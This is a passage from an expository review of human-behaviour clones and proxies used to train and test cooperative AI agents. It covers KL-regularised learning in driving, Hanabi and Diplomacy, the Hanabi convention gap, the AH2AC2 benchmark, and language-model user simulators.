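Thirty minutes of data raised the score on a standard measure of similarity to human traffic from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data didn't raise it further. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the clone's quality limits the score. That seems doubtful, because their clones drove much better with 30 hours of data than with 30 minutes, and this had no effect on the score.

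In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) also found that the quality of the human model made little difference. Their learner scored 0.741 when they replaced the small clone with a large model of human traffic, compared with 0.710 for self-play without a penalty. With a much weaker traffic model, which itself scored only 0.636, the learner still scored 0.732.

All these tests used simulations or recordings. Recorded drivers can't slow down for an agent or take advantage of its caution, so we don't know how much of the improvement would carry over to real traffic.

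### What happens to variety

The penalty can preserve the mix of human choices, whereas nothing in ordinary reinforcement learning does so. If two routes round a counter are equally good, the formula keeps the clone's 60/40 split between left and right. If the left route is worth 0.1 more, the split becomes 62/38 at λ = 1 and 80/20 at λ = 0.1.

The KL penalty can preserve variety because it compares whole distributions of actions. Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding the learner for each action according to its log-probability under the traffic model. If all actions are otherwise equally good, the learner maximises that reward by always taking the most likely one. In their experiments, this reward reduced variety and barely changed the similarity score, while the KL penalty preserved variety and raised the score.

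An agent can also lose variety when it chooses an action. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues' agent chose the single action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a). In the worked example, this rule always selects the clone's most likely action when λ is above 0.72 and the other action when λ is below it. Bakhtin and colleagues instead raised λ on the first turn of Diplomacy, which made their agent's openings more varied and more like people's.

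If the clone gives an action probability zero, the learner never takes it, whatever the value of λ, because the formula multiplies by τ(a). If the clone chooses between two actions and takes one of them only once in 10,000 times, that action must be worth about 9.2λ more than the other before the learner takes it half the time. The piKL search in Diplomacy is stricter, since it considers only the 30 or so actions drawn from the clone.

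This may be one reason Hanabi experts did better with each other than with piKL3. Hu and colleagues note that experts share well-known conventions and tend to play on other websites, so the training data probably contained few examples of those conventions.

The two driving studies by Cornelisse and colleagues use the KL divergence in the other direction, which penalises the learner for dropping human actions but still allows new ones. For example, suppose the clone always takes an action with reward 0 and never takes one with reward 1. At λ = 0.25, the best policy takes the rewarded action 75% of the time. But the learner can still pick up the clone's faults. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that a stronger penalty made their agents leave the road more often.

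Using a range of λ values adds another kind of variety, because different values can represent players of different strength. Hu and colleagues' second clone scored 21.8 with a copy of itself at λ = 10 and 22.7 at λ = 1. They drew a λ value for each player and kept it for the whole game, so that the player's strength stayed consistent.

But λ describes only how much a player gives up human habits for reward. It can't distinguish the clockwise cooks from the anticlockwise ones in the earlier example, so a learner that stays close to a clone trained on both groups would still go clockwise on some trips and anticlockwise on others.

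## Clones as substitutes for people in tests

Testing a cooperative agent with people is slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues, for example, paid 73 people an average of $19.46 an hour to play short games of Overcooked with six agents. A clone can play thousands of games at little cost, and another research group can later test a new agent with the same partner. Many researchers therefore report scores with a human proxy, such as the Overcooked clones described earlier, sometimes without testing the agent with people.

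The training clone and the test clone may both lack some human behaviours, in which case the test won't show how well the agent handles them. Suppose one person in twenty leaves finished soups on the counter for the other cook to deliver. If neither clone ever does this, an agent that ignores those soups will lose nothing in the test but will be a poor partner for those people. Liang and colleagues point out that the usual Overcooked proxy covers only some of the ways people play. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing cooperation with new partners, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that such proxies aren't enough to fully compare training methods.

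In most games it's hard to tell which behaviours a clone lacks, especially when an action has a meaning that only the players know. The card game Hanabi is an exception, because researchers can calculate how well players would do if they took every hint literally.

### The convention gap

Hanabi players see each other's cards but not their own. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out all the partner's cards that match. A play fails if the card isn't the next one in its colour.

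Experienced players read more into a hint than its literal content. If Ana tells Ben only that a card is red, he doesn't know its number, but he may play it at once because they both use a colour hint to mean "play this".

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated the exact probability that each played card would fail, using only the literal hints and the cards in view. They then defined

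convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

In one of their examples, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. The next cards needed are the red 2 and the blue 4. After the player rules out the copies in view, eight cards are possible: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, one blue 5, and two blue 4s. Three of these would succeed, so the predicted failure rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made 100 plays like this and only ten failed, the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates would be 52.5 percentage points.

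Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what has happened in the game. A positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, since a partner who simply tends to hint playable cards also produces one. An agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe has a gap of exactly zero, however informative its partner is.

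The gap was 26.2 points for pairs of people and −0.6 for pairs of simple rule-based agents. It also depends on the partner. When people played with three different AI agents, the predicted failure rate of the cards they played was similar with each (38% to 41%), but their gap ranged from 6.2 to 24.1 points.

### Where people and agents differ

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, broke the gap down by situation. They compared 425 human games from the website hanab.live with games by agents trained in a series of levels using *off-belief learning*. Level 1 agents learn to take their partner's past actions literally. Agents at each later level interpret those actions as if an agent from the level below had chosen them, so they can infer more from them. The overall gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, compared with 26.2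 for people.

People and level 5 were almost equal on the most common convention, playing a card as soon as the partner gives a colour hint about it. The gap was 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5. The largest difference was in *indirect reference*, where a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. For example, Ana names the colour of one of Ben's cards, and he plays another card, in an agreed position, that she has told him nothing about. Based only on the literal content of the hints, such plays should have failed 69.6% of the time, but people's failed only 5.7% of the time. Level 5 rarely makes them. The hanab.live community publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players would probably use indirect reference much less.

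Game scores are a poor guide to these differences. Level 5 averaged 24.2 points a game and the people averaged 18.5, although the people had the larger convention gap. Fukushima and Puphal also blocked the kind of play that contributed most to level 5's gap. The score fell by 0.39 points a game, but it also fell by 0.27 when they blocked the same number of plays at random. Blocking the top eight kinds together lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the total drop from blocking each kind separately, because the agents could no longer replace one kind with another. A proxy might therefore lose a single convention with little effect on its score.

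### A clone of 1,700 human games

Fukushima and Puphal then trained a clone on 1,700 games from a second hanab.live collection. It kept the commonest convention. When it played its newest card immediately after a colour hint about that card, its gap was 59.9 points, compared with 56.8 for level 5 and about 51 for people. But it lost the rarer conventions. The table gives the gap in percentage points, for people in both collections and for the clone:

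| Situation | Share of plays in the second collection | People, first collection | People, second collection | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect reference by colour | 1.1% | +61.3 | +48.9 | −5.7 |
| Indirect reference by number | 0.8% | +41.1 | +39.9 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | 1.1% | +48.8 | +37.2 | −32.0 |
| Older card, with no hint about it | 0.7% | +43.2 | +35.3 | −17.6 |

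Fukushima and Puphal compare the clone with people in the first collection, but comparing it with the second collection is fairer because the clone learned from it. The difference is still very large. When the clone played its newest card without a hint about it, the play failed 95.5% of the time, although this figure comes from few plays. The clone had learned that people sometimes play such cards but had not learned when they do so.

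To check whether cloning from so few games destroys conventions in general, the researchers trained a *control clone* on games between level-5 agents, using the same network, amount of data and length of training as for the human clone. Across all situations, its gaps correlated at 0.93 with those of the agents it copied, so cloning had preserved the overall pattern. But the control clone also lost much of a rare behaviour. On newest cards with no hint about them, its gap was 2.6 points, compared with 23.5 for the level-5 agents. Rarity therefore seems to explain at least part of the human clone's losses.

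Neither clone could play properly with a copy of itself. The human clone scored zero in every game, and the control clone scored zero in 97% of games. Fukushima and Puphal therefore paired each clone with a *frozen partner* for 500 games and measured only the clone's plays. The frozen partner was a level-5 agent whose policy didn't change.

This partner makes the results harder to interpret. Level 5 hardly ever responds to indirect references, so it probably doesn't intend its own hints as indirect references. Even a human expert who took them that way might fail often. Fukushima and Puphal argue that the partner can't fully explain the result for newest cards without a hint, because the control clone did better with the same partner. But the control clone had an advantage, because it had learned from games by agents just like this partner. The experiment is good evidence that the human clone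 plays such cards at the wrong moments with a level-5 agent, but weaker evidence about how it would respond to a person's indirect hint. A more direct test would take held-out human games in which someone responded correctly to such a hint and measure the probability the clone gives to that play.

More data helped the control clone. When the clones played with copies of themselves, the correlation with level 5 was 0.84 with 1,858 games of data, 0.92 with 5,000 and 0.97 with 20,000. With 20,000 games, the clone's overall gap was 21.2 points, almost the same as the original agent's 21.7. The researchers didn't repeat this with human games, but they note that a much larger human dataset might preserve the rare conventions too.

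### The AH2AC2 benchmark

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* describes a Hanabi benchmark, AH2AC2, whose proxies learned from far more data. The researchers trained clones on 147,621 games from hanab.live, 101,096 with two players and the rest with three, then refined them with regularised self-play. This made them much more reliable. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones had scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, compared with at most 0.1% for the refined proxies.

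Each entrant to the benchmark gets 3,079 human games to learn from, then a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies. The organisers keep the proxies on their server so that nobody can train an agent to exploit them.

The researchers found that on held-out human games, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, three and eight percentage points below the plain clones. When a hint was possible, the proxies gave one 45% and 48% of the time, compared with 47% for people. These averages could hide the kind of loss that Fukushima and Puphal found. A proxy that completely lost a convention affecting 1% of moves would lose at most one percentage point of accuracy.

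The table gives average two-player scores with the proxies. The last two rows are reference values, because they rely on the full dataset, which entrants don't receive:

| Partner for the proxies | Score |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.0 |
| Agent trained with a clone of the released games | 19.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.1 |
| Agent trained with a clone of the full dataset | 22.6 |
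| The proxies themselves | 22.8 |

The agent trained with a clone of the full dataset did almost as well with the proxies as the proxies did with each other. It may be an excellent partner for people, but we can't tell from this test, because the clone it trained with learned from the same games as the proxies. Hu and colleagues' earlier Hanabi agent scored two points lower with experts than with the clone it had trained with.

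The top agent on the leaderboard uses off-belief learning, which involves no human data, and Fukushima and Puphal found that none of the method's levels learned indirect reference. If the AH2AC2 proxies use this convention, the agent's score already reflects its failure to understand it. If the proxies have lost the convention, experienced people may find the agent harder to play with than its score suggests. Fukushima and Puphal did not measure these proxies, which had further training and learned from about 60 times as many two-player games as the clone they did measure. The AH2AC2 researchers say the ultimate validation would be to have the proxies play with people, which they leave to future work.

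### Language models as simulated people

A language model begins as a kind of clone, since it learns to predict text written largely by people. Developers now use language models to play customers, patients and other users when they test AI assistants. But most of these models have had further training to make them helpful assistants, and a helpful assistant doesn't write like a typical user.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained a model called UserLM-8b to write the user's side of a conversation. From about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, the model learned to predict each user message given the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. It also learned when to end the conversation, which ordinary assistants rarely do when they play a user.

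UserLM-8b's opening messages were about as varied as real users'. On a measure that is higher when two messages share fewer words, UserLM-8b scored 94.6%, real users 94.0% and GPT-4o, playing a user, 74.4%. When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in coding and maths tasks, the assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

Naous and colleagues take the lower score to be more realistic, but they didn't have people do the same tasks. UserLM-8b also left out more of the optional details than GPT-4o did (38% compared with 15%) and often added demands that weren't in the task. If real users add such demands less often, the simulator could make the assistant look worse than it is.

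Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 customer service tasks, with the same AI agent serving them. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to be polite, give all the relevant details at once and complain too little. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

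A simulated user can be more difficult without being more realistic. The agent being tested succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty in following a complicated role. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, it scored 62, while the best simulator scored 76 and one group of people compared with another scored 93.

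Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured variety more directly. They had a language model describe how the user behaved in each of thousands of conversations, sorted the descriptions into 500 groups, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group. To check the groups, they showed people three descriptions, two from the same group, and people picked the odd one out 87% of the time.

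For coding conversations, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.03 between two sets of real users and 0.25 between real users and the best of 24 simulators. For writing, the figures were 0.02 and 0.41. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but it had been trained on conversations from the same dataset. The simulators missed behaviours that real users show and added others that real users rarely show. Combining two simulators with different habits gave a closer match to real users than either one alone.

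Giving a model a character to play doesn't necessarily make its behaviour more varied. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) found that simulated coding users with personas from a standard collection still behaved much alike. Its own method extracts attributes of user behaviour from real conversations, then gives simulated users different combinations of them. This brought every simulator tested much closer to the mix of behaviour among real users.

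### Changing partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma

People also change their behaviour when their partner changes. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested whether five small open models do the same. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. They get three points each if both cooperate and one each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets four.

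In an earlier experiment, people cooperated 56.1% of the time over 100 rounds when partners stayed the same and 28.5% when partners changed. This makes sense because a partner who stays can return a favour in the next round. None of the models showed a comparable fall. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

The setup makes this a weak test of how the models would react to real strangers. In the condition with changing partners, each model was told that its opponent would change, but it played against an agent without memory. Qwen earned 300 points in 100 rounds, which is possible only if its opponent cooperated every time too, so no opponent took advantage of it. The models are also much smaller than the best current ones. Still, telling these models that their partner would change wasn't enough to make them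 react as people did.

### What a proxy should be able to do

A proxy should reproduce rare behaviours, but these hardly affect an average, so researchers need to test them separately. In the hanab.live games, players made about 21 plays per game, so a behaviour that accounts for 1% of plays would appear only about 20 times in a hundred test games. It's more efficient to collect situations in which people showed the behaviour, start the proxy from each one, and see how often it does the same.

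A clone should also react to its partner as people do. Averages can be misleading here. Across both conditions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Phi cooperated 39% of the time and people 42%, but between the conditions Phi's rate moved in the opposite direction to people's. A better test is to change one thing about the partner and compare the change in the clone's behaviour with the change in people's.

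In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), an agent trained with the MEP population always went anticlockwise round one Overcooked kitchen. People easily adjusted to this and rated the agent slightly above COLE, the paper's own agent. The MEP agent did worse with less capable artificial partners. Comparisons that use a proxy that can't adjust to a predictable partner will therefore undervalue agents like this one.

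A set of proxies should vary as much as people do, and each proxy should be as consistent as one person. Mehri and colleagues' method can check the overall mix, but it wouldn't detect whether every simulated user switched style from one conversation to the next. To check for that, researchers need several recordings of each person, labelled with who made them. The games AH2AC2 released have no player identifiers, so entrants can't use them for this test.

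Finally, a proxy should rank agents in the same order as people do. A proxy that adds five points to every agent's score can still identify the best one. Zhang and colleagues tested their agents with both cloned proxies and people, and their own agent came first in both tests. This is encouraging, but with six agents in the human test, two unrelated rankings would agree on the winner one time in six. Agreement on the whole order would be much stronger evidence, since it would happen by chance only one time in 720.

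As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Researchers can then report whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same. The comparison should include agents trained with and without clones, because a clone standing in for a person is most likely to favour an agent that learned from a similar clone.
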